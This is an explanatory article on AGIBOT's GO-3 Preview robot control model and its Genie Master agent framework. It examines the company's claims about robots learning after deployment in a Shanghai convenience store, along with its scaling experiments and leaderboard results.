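# AGIBOT's GO-3 Preview: how its robots learn from their mistakes after deployment, and what was measured

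## What GO-3 Preview is and why robots usually stop learning once they are at work

GO-3 Preview is a robot control model made by AGIBOT, a Shanghai robotics company. It turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot's arms. Yao Maoqing, AGIBOT's co-founder and co-president, presented it at the company's Innovation Day on 29 October 2026, according to *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026), a short item on the financial news portal 东方财富网. Two days earlier, AGIBOT had released Genie Master, an agent framework in which a reasoning model plans the work, calls on the robot's skills and judges the results. AGIBOT claims that the two together let a robot keep improving from its own failures after it has started a job.

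The most widely repeated result comes from a single Shanghai convenience store, where AGIBOT's G2 robot ran Genie Master. 张 (2026) reported in *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* for the Shanghai Observer that the share of task workflows the robot completed rose from 28.6% on the first day to 85.7%, where it held steady after the fifth day. A workflow is a whole sequence, such as packing hot food or restocking a shelf, and the robot gets credit only for finishing it. The 85.7% is therefore not a general score for GO-3 Preview. AGIBOT released the figure four days before the start of the 24-hour live broadcast that made the store famous, so it does not come from the broadcast either.

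### The company and its robot

AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, over 43% of the more than 22,000 that the market research firm Counterpoint counted worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). On 28 June the company finished its 15,000th robot, less than three months after its 10,000th. That robot, a G2, went the same day to a factory run by the manufacturer Hprose, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026).

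The robot in the store is a G2. It has two arms and a head but moves on wheels, though reporters usually call it a humanoid. It sees through cameras in its head and at its wrists. Since March 2026, G2 robots have loaded and unloaded tablets at a test station in a factory of the electronics maker Longcheer. 张 also lists chip packaging and testing, metro security checks, and warehouse picking among their jobs.

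Most humanoids still don't do jobs like these. According to Counterpoint figures cited by Gasgoo, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped by all makers went to entertainment, commercial performances, education and data collection, while about 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. A robot on a stage can repeat a rehearsed routine for months without learning anything, so learning on the job has only recently begun to matter commercially.

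### How a robot comes to hang a packet on a hook

In one store task, for example, the robot has to hang a packet of snacks on a shelf hook by the hole in the top of the packet.

The policy is the part of the system that chooses the robot's next movement from what it currently senses. Once the gripper holds the packet, the policy receives the latest camera images, outputs a short stretch of arm motion, and repeats this with new images until the packet hangs or falls. Engineers used to train such policies for one task at a time, and a policy trained on one hook and one packet tended to fail on others. *ACoT-VLA* (Zhong, 2026), a paper whose code AGIBOT hosts, describes how the field has converged on vision-language-action models (VLAs) to get past that limit.

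A VLA starts from a model that already handles images and text, so it can connect the word "hook" with the look of a hook before it ever moves an arm. The image-and-text model encodes the camera picture and the instruction ("hang the packet on the empty hook") into a set of internal numbers, and a second component, the action decoder, turns those numbers into movement. An embodied foundation model is a large neural network of this general kind, trained on many robot tasks so that it can serve as the starting point for many jobs. GO-3 Preview is one, with an added step that predicts how the scene will develop.

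Such a model gets its abilities in stages. In the first, pre-training, the network sees a great many tasks, most of them unrelated to hooks, and learns how bags sag, how objects slip and how an arm approaches a shelf. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells products in this market, argues in *Beyond VLAs* that a model pre-trained this way needs far less task-specific data to adapt to a new arm or gripper.

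Post-training then makes the model reliable at chosen tasks. In the simplest version, a human operator repeatedly steers the robot through hanging packets, and the network adjusts until it can reproduce the motion by itself. AGIBOT's post-training system, Genie Evolver, mixes practice in simulation with practice on real robots.

Post-deployment learning is lasting improvement that a robot gains from its work. A robot that misses a hook, backs off and succeeds on the second try has usefully recovered from an error, but it has learned something only if its first try the next day goes better. The lasting change can be in the policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the harness (the prompts, memory and rules around the weights), and AGIBOT works on both.

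### Why the learning stops

The trained robot may then be put to work in a shop where the hooks are smaller than the ones it practised on and a price label hides the hook from its head camera. 紫牛新闻's *机器人打工也懂“吃一堑长一智”* (2026), a newspaper report on the launch of Genie Master, uses this example. The robot reaches, misses and drops the packet. Unless something else in the system intervenes, it will do much the same again, however many times it has failed, because its weights and its view haven't changed.

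Ordinarily, an engineer then goes through the recordings and finds that the problem is what the robot can see, not its grip. Operators record new demonstrations with small hooks and labels. The engineer retrains the policy, checks that it can still do its older tasks, and loads it back onto the robot. The newspaper describes the old routine as programmers having to follow the robot around and change its code. This process works, but it takes skilled labour each time the robot meets something new, such as the different hooks in the next shop.

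More demonstrations beforehand would help only up to a point. An expert who hangs a packet properly never shows the robot a packet sliding off the tip of the hook, so the policy has no example of what to do from there. AGIBOT made this argument itself in August 2026, when it published training data covering 14 tasks, such as plugging in network cables and unlocking a door with a key. According to 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026), the data include expert demonstrations and rollouts, which are recordings of the robot's successful and failed attempts when acting on its own policy. The failed rollouts show the limits of what the policy can do. The data also include attempts in which a person took over midway, with recordings of what the robot was doing beforehand, the takeover and the correction. These are rich training material, but collecting them still requires a person standing by.

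All this is harder in shops than in factories. Ren Guanghui, a vice president of AGIBOT's embodied intelligence research centre, told Gasgoo that factory and sorting work is relatively fixed and mostly tests rhythm, precision and reliability. In a store, tasks get in each other's way: "Restocking might block a pickup spot; cleaning could clog an aisle." Nobody can record demonstrations of every such conflict in advance. 张 quotes Yao as telling the Innovation Day audience that a demo tests how well a single ability works at its best, while productive work tests how well the whole system works at its worst.

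*ACE-Brain-0.5*, a July 2026 paper from another group, also argues that existing systems handle separate parts of the cycle of acting, checking and improving. End-to-end policies are good at generating movements but often weak at planning a long job or judging whether it is going well. Robot agents can direct tools and specialist models. In the shop, the component that can hang a packet may be unable to detect that the packet is on the floor, while a component that could detect it cannot move the arm.

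### The same promise, twice before

AGIBOT launched the first model in this series, Genie Operator-1 (GO-1), on 10 March 2025. In its press release, carried by Barchart as *AgiBot unveils universal embodied foundation model Genie Operator-1 (GO-1)*, the company listed "continuous self-evolution" as a selling point, along with learning from human videos and adapting to different robot bodies.

The research behind GO-1 shows what the phrase meant at that stage. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, presents a collection of more than a million recorded robot movements across 217 tasks, with people checking their quality. The project page, OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo*, describes a cycle in which the team collects a small set of demonstrations, trains a policy, deploys it, sees where it falls short, and changes how the demonstrations are collected.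 The stated purpose of this feedback loop was better data, and it relied on the research team, rather than the robot, to diagnose what went wrong.

GO-2 followed on 9 April 2026 and mainly addressed a different fault. AGIBOT had found that GO-1 could produce a reasonable plan and then fail to follow it, with errors accumulating over long tasks. GO-2 was meant to tie the movements to the plan. A slower module lays out a sequence of intended actions, and a faster one follows it, using camera images to make corrections. The Robot Report covered the launch largely in AGIBOT's own words.

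AGIBOT's claims about learning had also grown. *The Unity of Reasoning and Action*, the company's statement accompanying GO-2, described collecting data continuously from fleets of robots, training on it in the cloud, and post-training online in real workplaces. It reported success rates two to four times higher with less than half the data, without specifying the tasks or the baseline, and concluded that GO-2 had become a "continuously evolving embodied system". AGIBOT's summary of that week's releases described a closed loop from data through simulation and model to deployment "that continuously feeds itself".

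A reader in October 2026 therefore had reason to be wary of a third similar announcement, but this one differs in two ways. First, AGIBOT now says that the robot's own agent diagnoses its failures. The company claims that during its time in the store, the G2 found the causes of its failures, changed its approach and kept what it had learned, without human demonstrations or debugging. IT之家's *智元发布具身Agent框架Genie Master* (2026) repeated this claim on the day Genie Master came out. In the hook example, the agent reportedly traced the misses to the blocked head camera and had the robot take a close look with its left wrist camera before hanging the packet with its right arm. Second, AGIBOT now gives a first-day rate and a later rate from a named kind of workplace, whereas for GO-2 it gave unexplained multiples.

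The claim of no human involvement goes further than what even favorable coverage says the field can do. 网易's *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (2026), published on the day of the GO-3 launch, says that most robots are at their smartest on the day they leave the factory, and presents GO-3 Preview as the solution. It also says that in embodied AI as a whole, learning after deployment can now run on real machines but still needs human intervention.

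### The October announcements, and who vouches for them

GO-3 Preview was one release in a planned series. 紫牛新闻's *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026) listed in advance seven AGIBOT launches between 22 and 30 October, including a data set on physical reasoning, a heavy-load version of the G2, Genie Master on the 27th, the new foundation model on the 29th and, on the 30th, a method for letting a fleet of robots learn from shared experience. In a broadcast after the launches, six G2 robots worked in a store in Shanghai's Xuhui district from 10 a.m. on 2 November to 10 a.m. on 3 November, serving customers, fetching goods, making coffee and clearing tables. Most English-language coverage dates from this point. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) led with the failure of two of the six robots in their trial.

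Nearly everything known about the system comes from AGIBOT, including much of what newspapers have reported. The company wrote the GO-1 press release and the GO-2 statement. *智元发布具身Agent框架 Genie Master* (2026), from the business newspaper 第一财经, attributes its few lines on the launch to AGIBOT. 张 gives the 85.7% figure in an account of what AGIBOT's managers told a forum at their own event, where Ren was the speaker on this subject. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) relays a report from another outlet, Humanoids Daily.

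The broadcast is somewhat better attested because it took place in public. The state news agency Xinhua covered it, and *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026) confirms that the store was open for normal business, but it too attributes the count of completed tasks to the company. None of these outlets reports having measured the robot's success rate itself, so ten articles repeating 85.7% count as one source. Relying on company figures is normal for a product launch and is not a sign that the number is wrong.

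Outsiders could check at least some of AGIBOT's claims if it published the software. On 29 October, Yao said that AGIBOT planned to make both GO-3 Preview and Genie Master fully open source by the end of 2026, as 路 (2026) reported in *智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源*. A week later, on 5 November, 中财网's *智元GO-3模型发布 机器人商业化加速落地* (2026) still described the model's release as a plan. The press appears not to have reported a release by 5 December, but AGIBOT may have uploaded the software to a code-hosting site without announcing it, and its deadline had not yet passed. The reported plan covers the model and the agent framework but doesn't mention the robot's logs from the store, which outsiders would need to recompute the 85.7%.

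## Training before deployment, and the tests of it

When a robot running GO-3 Preview is first deployed, it can rely only on its earlier training. AGIBOT gave the model a new internal design, trained it on a large collection of robot recordings, and uses a separate system, Genie Evolver, to train it on chosen tasks. The company cites two scaling experiments and first place on three leaderboards as evidence that this produces a capable robot.

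### A model that predicts before it moves

An ordinary VLA turns camera images and an instruction straight into movement, without having to represent what the movement will cause. 36氪's *部署态加速，智元要打通物理AI全链路* (2026), a business news site's account of the launch, gives the example of a robot that reaches for a cup and knocks over whatever is next to it. GO-3 Preview's design, the World Reasoning Action Model (WRAM), takes in several camera views and the instruction, works out the task and the state of the scene, predicts how the scene will develop, and uses that prediction to generate the movement. In the snack packet example, a useful prediction would include the packet swinging when the arm stops short of the hook.

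WRAM resembles designs that researchers call world action models. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) describes these models as predicting what will happen if the robot takes a given action under the present physical constraints. In NVIDIA's version, a single model outputs both the arm's movement and a video of what the cameras should see if the arm carries it out. To support this design, NVIDIA trained two policies with the same recipe, data and compute. One started from a basic saved state of the network, and the other from a state that had already learned from action data in many domains. The first had a success rate of 28.1% on a test called RoboLab, and the second 36.8%. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but the two policies differed in their earlier training, so the result is better evidence for broad pre-training than for prediction itself.

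网易 names three mechanisms inside WRAM. CoAE is the visual encoder, the part that turns camera pictures into internal numbers. Matching a photograph with a caption may require only the information that a packet is near a hook, but controlling an arm requires the position of the hole in the packet and the angle of the packet's tilt. CoAE therefore extracts features meant for control, namely the positions and shapes of objects and how they lie relative to one another. The "AE" may stand for autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing an image and rebuilding it, but that is a guess from the name.

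SVP, the visual planner, generates the whole predicted future in a single step, probably for speed. Many image generators start from noise and refine it over many rounds, and a robot that waits for every round is working from an old picture by the time it moves. A single pass is quicker but usually less accurate. A good test of the design would be to measure how often SVP's predicted scene matches what then happens, but there seems to be no public figure for this. 36氪 also reports that the model runs through several possible outcomes and chooses the most reliable. That would need some way of scoring the outcomes, which the article doesn't describe.

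Judging by its name, KASO (knowledge-aligned selective optimisation) is a training method. A known problem with VLAs is that training on arm movements can damage what the underlying model learned from images and text. For example, the arm may move more smoothly while the model gets worse at identifying which packet an instruction refers to. A selective method would presumably let the new training change some things and protect others. It is unclear whether KASO selects among weights, training examples or the errors that training corrects, and anyone trying to reproduce the model would need to know.

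AGIBOT does not seem to have published a technical report on GO-3 Preview by early December 2026, although GO-1 had a research paper. Outsiders most need an ablation, an experiment in which the developers remove one part, retrain, and measure how performance changes. Without one, they can't tell whether GO-3's results come from WRAM, the data, or a bigger network.

### The recordings and the practice

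AGIBOT pre-trained GO-3 Preview on AGIBOT WORLD 2026, which 网易 describes as a real-robot collection on the scale of a million, without giving the unit. If the unit is recorded movements, the new set may be no larger than the old one, because *AgiBot World Colosseo* already reported over a million in 2025, from five kinds of setting. For GO-2, AGIBOT instead cited "tens of thousands of hours" of interaction data. The failed and corrected attempts that the company published in August are one instalment of the 2026 collection. It isn't clear how much of the collection went into GO-3 Preview, or whether AGIBOT added unpublished recordings.

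Next, Genie Evolver combines simulated and real practice. Commonly in robotics, a policy first practices in simulation, where it can attempt a task thousands of times in parallel and dropping a packet does no harm. Engineers then move the policy to real robots, where its errors reveal inaccuracies in the simulator. AGIBOT has at least two simulators that could be used for this. Genie Sim computes the physics of a scene. Genie Envisioner 2.0 is a learned model of how a scene changes, in which, according to AGIBOT, robots can train "without relying solely on costly real-world trial and error". It is unclear which of them, if either, Genie Evolver uses.

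Measurements on AGIBOT's own robot show why practice on real machines is still necessary. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColiseum*, replayed recorded commands in a simulated G2 and compared the motion with the real arm's. The joints matched well, with typical errors between 0.035 and about one degree, but objects were harder to match. Tuning the simulated contact properties for handing over a shuttlecock slightly increased the error in its position, from 20.47 to 21.05 pixels. Tuning reduced the error for a pen, but the researchers still rejected the new settings because a smaller error in the image doesn't establish that the grasp would hold. A soft, shiny packet of snacks is probably at least as hard to simulate as a pen.

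网易 reports that the finished system can do hundreds of tasks out of the box and matches or beats humans at some difficult operations, but its summary identifies neither the operations nor the humans. 张 gives no success rates from before and after Genie Evolver, so no effect of this stage has been published.

### More data, then a larger model

At the forum on 29 October, AGIBOT presented results from two pre-training experiments on 100 tasks from 20 classes of skill. All the tests were zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training or examples for the task. Average success rose from 13.4% to 56.4% with more training data, and from 56.2% to 73.2% with a larger model. 张 concludes that physical intelligence is starting to follow a verifiable scaling law.

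Chance is unlikely to explain these gains, so if AGIBOT ran the tests fairly, performance really did improve. 张 doesn't give the number of trials per task, but even if AGIBOT ran each task only once, the standard error of an average over 100 tasks would be at most five percentage points. The 43-point gain from data is much larger than that, and the 17-point gain from model size would still be more than twice the standard error of the difference between two such averages.

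A scaling law is a stronger claim. Researchers who established such laws for language models trained many models, over a wide range of sizes, and found that error fell along a smooth curve. In the simplest version, the failure rate E depends on the amount of data D as

E = A × D^(−α)

where A is a constant and α sets how quickly more data pays off. Any two points fit such a curve, just as any two points fit a straight line. Worse, AGIBOT's published figures don't fix α even if the law holds, because they omit the amounts of data. The failure rate roughly halved, from 86.6% to 43.6%. If that took ten times the data, α is about 0.30, and halving failures again would take ten times more. If it took a hundred times the data, α is about 0.15 and the next halving needs another hundredfold. A robotics company might manage a tenfold increase in a few years. A hundredfold increase in recordings from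 real robots would be another matter.

The curve might also flatten, which two endpoints can't show. A convincing test would use perhaps five or six data sizes, fit the curve to the smaller ones, and predict the largest result before training the largest model. AGIBOT would have to publish the data amounts, parameter counts and computing power, and say what it held fixed. More data usually comes with more variety and longer training, either of which could explain the improvement. 网易 quotes Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, as saying that the point is to find the right thing to scale.

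To support the phrase "zero-shot", AGIBOT would also need to report how similar the closest training tasks were to the test tasks. As a data set grows, it is more likely to contain something very close to a test task. For example, practising hanging keys on hooks would help a model a good deal when it is tested on hanging a cup. Learning from similar tasks is a good way for a robot to improve, but success on a similar task shows less about how the robot would handle an unfamiliar job. 张 also doesn't specify whether the 100 tasks ran on real robots or in simulation.

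The second experiment starts at 56.2%, very close to where the first ends. A plausible guess is that AGIBOT kept the larger amount of data and then enlarged the model. If so, the small difference between the two figures could be run-to-run variation, and the two experiments together would show a rise from 13.4% to 73.2%.

### Three leaderboards

In the same week, according to 路, GO-3 Preview ranked first in three evaluations of embodied AI: RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum. The launch reports by 张, 路 and 36氪 give the rankings but no scores or margins.

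*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rules of the three. It includes 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. Each policy gets 50 attempts per task, and the overall score is the average across the five categories. The organisers supply 100 recorded demonstrations for each of 34 training tasks and none for the unfamiliar instructions. On the real robots, none of which is AGIBOT's, three evaluators score every attempt without knowing whose policy they are watching.

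A non-profit foundation maintains the board with academic partners, and companies take no part in the official evaluation. Under the July rules, a verified entry also requires the developer to release the trained model, the code and the instructions for reproducing the result. AGIBOT had still not released GO-3 Preview in October, so its result could not have been verified unless the company had already handed over the version it entered or the organisers had changed their rules.

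A model can also rank first on this board while failing most of the time. The leader in August, DM0.5 from the Chinese company Dexmal, had an average success rate of 19.34%, according to Liangjiang New Area's *Liangjiang company tops RoboDojo benchmark for embodied AI* (2026). Simate, a three-month-old company, took the lead in September, according to 模速空间's *超越GPT-6 Astra登顶RoboDojo，成立3个月的Simate让机器人学会「设计下一个自己」* (2026). AGIBOT claimed first place in October. Because the board had three leaders in three months, first place in October is weak evidence of who leads in December.

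RoboTwin is an older series of tests from the team that later built RoboDojo. It tests two-armed manipulation in simulation while varying the objects, lighting and clutter. Chen and colleagues consider their newer test, RoboDojo, harder. It puts up to 25 stray objects on the table, compared with at most 10 in RoboTwin 2.0. Because the same researchers' idea of a good test shaped both, winning on both is somewhat weaker evidence than winning on two independent tests.

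RoboColiseum is more closely connected to AGIBOT. AGIBOT's Yao Maoqing, who presented GO-3 Preview, is one of two corresponding authors on its paper. Many of the tasks use AGIBOT's G2 robot, which the company's engineers know better than other entrants do. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) describes a platform with the same four categories and the same number of simulated tasks, 78, as advertised for RoboColiseum. So AGIBOT's people help run one of the three contests that AGIBOT says it won.

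That is a conflict of interest, but the server tests each entry on hidden layouts and compares the scores with those on the official set, and people review the submissions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well these checks work. The table they published doesn't seem to favor AGIBOT, though. ACoT-VLA, whose code AGIBOT hosts, ranks eighth of the 12 policies they chose to list in November.

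GO-3 Preview isn't in that table under its own name. The top policy, Prime-0, has the same scores, to two decimals in all four categories, as an entry called Paimon in an October table, so someone evidently renamed it. AGIBOT may have entered GO-3 under another name, or GO-3 may have led a single category or fallen outside the table's selection. Yin and colleagues reproduce the complete public leaderboard for the newer tasks, Season II, and GO-3 is not among its 11 systems.

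In the first season, a task's score is the average over its steps. A robot that always managed three of four steps but never finished the task would score 75 out of 100 by this method and zero by the store's measure.

Yin and colleagues compared simulated and real performance on 22 combinations of robot and task and found a correlation of 0.97, so combinations that are hard in simulation tend to be hard in reality. This doesn't guarantee that simulated rankings of models predict real ones, though *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) treats such agreement as a guarantee. Two models a point apart could easily swap places on real hardware while the correlation across tasks stayed at 0.97.

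### Did it beat GPT-6 Astra?

网易 reported that GO-3 Preview beat GPT-6 Astra and other general models on RoboDojo. The comparison mattered to AGIBOT because investors and engineers had begun to ask whether general models would make specialised robot models pointless. In *具身下半场怎么打？*, 齐 (2026) reports that Yao described the three leaderboards as the ones recently used to assess GPT-6's abilities with robots.

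The best-documented comparison of this kind is on RoboColiseum. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four general models to simulated robots through a harness called Agent2Act. Yao is again a corresponding author. At each turn, the model receives camera images, the robot's measured position and a short history of its earlier decisions, then proposes a target for the gripper. The harness checks that the arm can reach the target, carries out the motion and shows the model the result. The models had no training on the tasks. The table lists results for two of them alongside several policies from the board, all scored out of 100.

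| System | Kind | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-0 (formerly Paimon) | robot policy | 89.61 | 67.91 | 66.13 | 86.53 | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | robot policy | 89.13 | 74.37 | 64.42 | 79.78 | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general model | 96.60 | 82.50 | 46.70 | 79.30 | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | general model | 99.35 | 78.33 | 45.86 | 80.42 | 75.99 |
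| DM0.5 | robot policy | 84.44 | 61.46 | 63.70 | 73.44 | 70.76 |
| ACoT-VLA | robot policy | 75.70 | 39.70 | 47.70 | 62.20 | 56.32 |

Overall, the best robot policy led Astra by about a point and a half. Astra was far better at following instructions but far worse at handling objects. All four general models scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. The published claim that GO-3 "beat GPT-6 Astra" could therefore mean either a narrow win on an average or a wide win at manipulation.

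The terms were also unequal, with advantages on both sides. Robot policies usually learn from demonstrations of the tasks or of similar ones. In Season II, each of the three VLAs on the board had 200 demonstrations per task. The general models had none, but they had unlimited time to think, though a limited number of actions, and could ask for depth measurements. Gemini 4 Argon ran at a medium setting because its answers at the high setting came too slowly for a large evaluation. Yin and colleagues rank general models and robot policies separately because of differences like these, and warn against reading the two boards as a controlled comparison. The conditions for Astra on RoboDojo are less clear. 模速空间's report of Simate's similar win in September gives no conditions.

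According to 齐, Yao argues for specialised models because general models take too long over each decision and need too much computing power for industrial work with tight timing. Huang and colleagues found the same two obstacles. This seems to me a better argument for GO-3 than its leaderboard rank, since a model that needs many seconds per movement can't serve a queue of customers, however well it plans.

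Astra no longer leads the general models. On Season II, which adds fine alignment, dexterous hands, whole-body movement and transfer between robots, it scores 13.73 overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 18.30. The best of the three robot policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, scores 11.22. On precision tasks such as plugging in a cable, Fable scores 33.04 and none of the robot policies reaches 5. π0.5 does better on tasks with robotic hands, where its 16.79 is about three times the best general model's score. GO-3 Preview's score on the Season II tasks would be more informative than another first place on the old ones. The leading robustness score on the old tasks rose from the 69.2 announced in *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026) to 86.53 in under two months.

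### The same weights at every attempt

GO-3 Preview probably gives a robot a better start than its predecessors did. The scaling gains are too large to dismiss, and the leaderboard claims also support this conclusion, despite the missing scores. But the robot still has much to improve. If a job consists of four tasks, each with an independent 73.2% chance of success, the robot will complete the whole job about 29% of the time. This is close to the store's first-day rate of 28.6%, but the match may well be chance, since nobody has published how many steps the store's workflows had or shown that its tasks were as hard as the test ones.

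None of these tests could detect learning after deployment, because they are designed to exclude it. On RoboDojo, a policy has the same weights on its fiftieth attempt at a task as on its first, and on the real robots, evaluators return every object to its prescribed place before each trial. A fair comparison between models requires these controls, but they also mean that a robot able to learn from dropping a packet would score no higher than one that would keep dropping it in the same way.

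How often a policy succeeds at the start affects how much it can learn from its attempts. If it hangs the packet one time in five, a later training round can build on those successes and compare them with the failures. A person or a reasoning model has to supply the missing idea when every attempt fails.

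## How a failure at work is turned into a lasting improvement

When a robot keeps missing a hook, Genie Master has the agent look for another approach. 网易's *Physical RSI第一站！便利店打工“人”自己进化，物理AI飞轮启动了* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the process. The robot attempts a task, and the agent studies the result, changes its guidance and has the robot try again. In quiet hours, the agent organises practice on whatever went badly, and the system stores what worked.

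### The hook behind the price label

AGIBOT's main example is the small, half-hidden hook in the Shanghai store. After the robot missed it, the agent reviewed the records of earlier attempts and found that the robot had failed because the head camera's resolution was too low for such a small hook and the label blocked part of the view. The agent then had the robot bring its left hand close to the hook so that the left wrist camera could show where it was. Once the agent had confirmed the position, the right hand hung the item.

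The robot could presumably already reach with its left hand and hang things with its right. The agent changed the camera and the order of the movements, changes a reasoning model can make without retraining.

AGIBOT vice president Ren Guanghui described two further checks in an interview for 物理Ai社's *RSI 是一个好概念，但有些实话还是要说* (2026). After the attempt, the system has to check whether the item is hanging securely and, if the attempt failed, whether the robot can withdraw safely. A shop needs both checks. The first is meant to catch problems such as a packet balanced on the tip of a hook, which can look properly hung in a photograph but fall a minute later.

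Published accounts differ on how many failures led the agent to change tactics. 紫牛新闻 reports that it did so immediately after a miss. 网易 also describes one miss at first, but later reports that the success rate on small hooks had been very low and that the agent worked from a record of failures. AGIBOT has not published that record or the success rates before and after the change.

The number of attempts matters because one success after a change is weak evidence that the change helped. Suppose the robot manages one hook in five by luck. If the agent tries three useless changes, once each, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one attempt will succeed. If the agent requires four successes in five attempts, a useless change will pass less than 1% of the time.

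The agent's diagnosis could also be partly wrong even though the remedy worked. A close look fixes both the low resolution and the blocked view, so the success doesn't show which of the two caused the misses. Moving the label aside for a few attempts with the head camera alone could settle this. If the robot then stopped missing, moving the labels might be a simpler fix than adding an arm movement at every hook.

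### What the agent and the arm exchange

The agent and the policy exchange information in a common format called the Embodied Execution Protocol (EEP). It has four interfaces, which cover capability, guidance, feedback and continuity.

The feedback interface gives the agent the physical result of each action. According to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), systems without such a link could send an order to hang the goods, but the agent could not learn why the attempt had failed.

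A robot can miss the hook because the policy misjudged the hook's position, the packet twisted in the gripper, or the arm bumped into the label. The first failure calls for a closer look, the second for a new grip, and the third for a different path. If the agent learns only that the packet isn't on the hook, it can only guess which failure occurred. A more capable model would also have to guess, because it would still lack the information needed to tell them apart.

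Under EEP, the policy sends back its current observations and the status of each subtask. If the grasp succeeded, the alignment failed and the head camera's image shows a label across the hook, the agent can rule out a twisted packet and try a closer look. It isn't clear how detailed the status reports are, or whether they include the forces on the gripper. Force readings would help detect a bump, which may not be visible in any image.

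The capability interface lists what the robot can currently do. The agent needs this list to know that the robot has a camera on its left wrist and a skill for moving that camera close to a shelf. The guidance interface sends instructions from the agent to the robot as spatial hints, references to particular objects and detailed requirements in words. To get the packet onto the hook, the agent might mark a point in the image, identify the packet and instruct the arm not to lower it until the packet's hole has passed the hook's tip.

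Such guidance works only if the policy can follow it. GO-1 could produce a sensible plan and then fail to carry it out, and a policy trained only on short commands may ignore everything after "hang the packet". AGIBOT has not published a test of how faithfully GO-3 Preview follows the agent's hints.

The continuity interface tracks the progress of a group of robots and the dependencies between their jobs, so that the system can reassign work or resume it after an interruption. If a customer's order interrupts restocking, for example, the system needs a record that the robot still has a packet in its gripper and that the hook is still empty. *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (聂, 2026), a Securities Times report, lists failed orders, order statuses that didn't update and robots getting in each other's way among the store's early problems. These are all coordination failures, which a better grasp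 would not have fixed.

Timing is also difficult because the agent reasons much more slowly than the arm moves. 网易 mentions a feature called temporal alignment, which presumably matches the agent's guidance to the right moment of the movement, but doesn't explain how it works.

### Practice when the shop is quiet

The agent looks for tasks that the robot repeatedly fails, performs unsteadily or takes too long to finish, and has the robot practise them when the store is quiet. It chooses the exercise, decides whether the result is good enough, and handles recovery and retries.

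Practice of this kind could supply the repeated trials that a single working shift may not. It also has an advantage over simulation, because the robot practises on the same hooks and labels it will work with the next day, whereas AGIBOT's simulator has trouble reproducing how objects behave on contact. However, each repetition takes time. After a successful hang, the robot has to take the packet off before it can practise again, and after a drop it has to find the packet on the floor or wait for someone to pick it up. Goods also get damaged. According to 紫牛新闻, the industry has yet to solve the problem of letting robots experiment boldly while keeping them safe.

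AGIBOT hasn't published how many hours its robots practised in the store, or how many successes the agent requires before it ends an exercise. Knowing the hours would help an outsider judge how much practice each improvement takes. If the robot practised a hook two hundred times overnight, the improvement would be real, but few shops could offer that much time for every new shelf.

### Harness RSI: a rule for the next day

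聂 reports that during the November broadcast a robot dropped a piece of cake because its grip force was wrong, then adjusted its gripper and tried again. AGIBOT has two ways of making such a correction last. The quicker is Harness RSI (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a disputed label), which changes the prompts, memory and rules for carrying out tasks but not the model weights or existing tool interfaces. The system records successes and failures while the robot works. A daily review turns these records into guidance for particular tasks, criteria for when a task is complete, recovery methods, and rules for working with other robots. These go into long-term memory, and the agent later loads the ones that suit the task and setting.

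Loading only some of the lessons is sensible, because a prompt containing all of them would take longer to process, and a rule about coffee cups could distract the agent when the task involves a hook. But the system then has to recognise that an old lesson applies to a new case, which depends on how the lesson was worded in the review.

For the hook, according to 新智元, the stored rule is roughly that the robot should first use its wrist camera to help locate a small target that is hard to see. The rule doesn't include hooks, price labels or which hand should do what, so another robot could apply it the next day to hanging towels or earphone cables without going through the same failures. 新智元 presents this transfer as part of how the system works but doesn't report how often it has succeeded.

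A rule this broad could also slow the robot down by making it take a second look at every small item on a crowded shelf, including those it would have picked up correctly anyway. The rule only states a preference, so the agent can still use its judgement, but a few unnecessary seconds per item would add up during the lunch rush. A narrower rule, such as "use the left wrist camera for the third hook on this shelf", would avoid this risk but be nearly useless. AGIBOT has not published how the review chooses between a narrow rule and a broad one.

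A written rule can't give the arm a skill it lacks. If the packet misses because the right hand shakes during the last centimetre, the agent may diagnose the cause correctly but have no useful rule to write, because the movement would need more training. Ren told 物理Ai社 that when the same kind of problem recurs, the remedy is either to adjust the rules for observing the scene or to add training for the movement.

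### Policy RSI: the same lesson in the weights

Even when a rule works, the robot depends on the agent at every hook to recognise the situation, load the rule, request the close view, interpret it and signal the right hand to proceed. Policy RSI retrains the policy on data from the robot's work so that it can handle the situation without this slow reasoning, which AGIBOT compares to muscle memory.

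The data record the problem, the adjustment and the result. For the hook, a record might contain the head camera's view of the half-hidden hook, the left hand's approach, the close-up from its wrist camera, and the right hand's successful hang. After some processing, the records go into the policy's next round of training. If the training works, the robot will bring up its left hand without being told to when it is instructed simply to hang the packet and a label lies across the hook.

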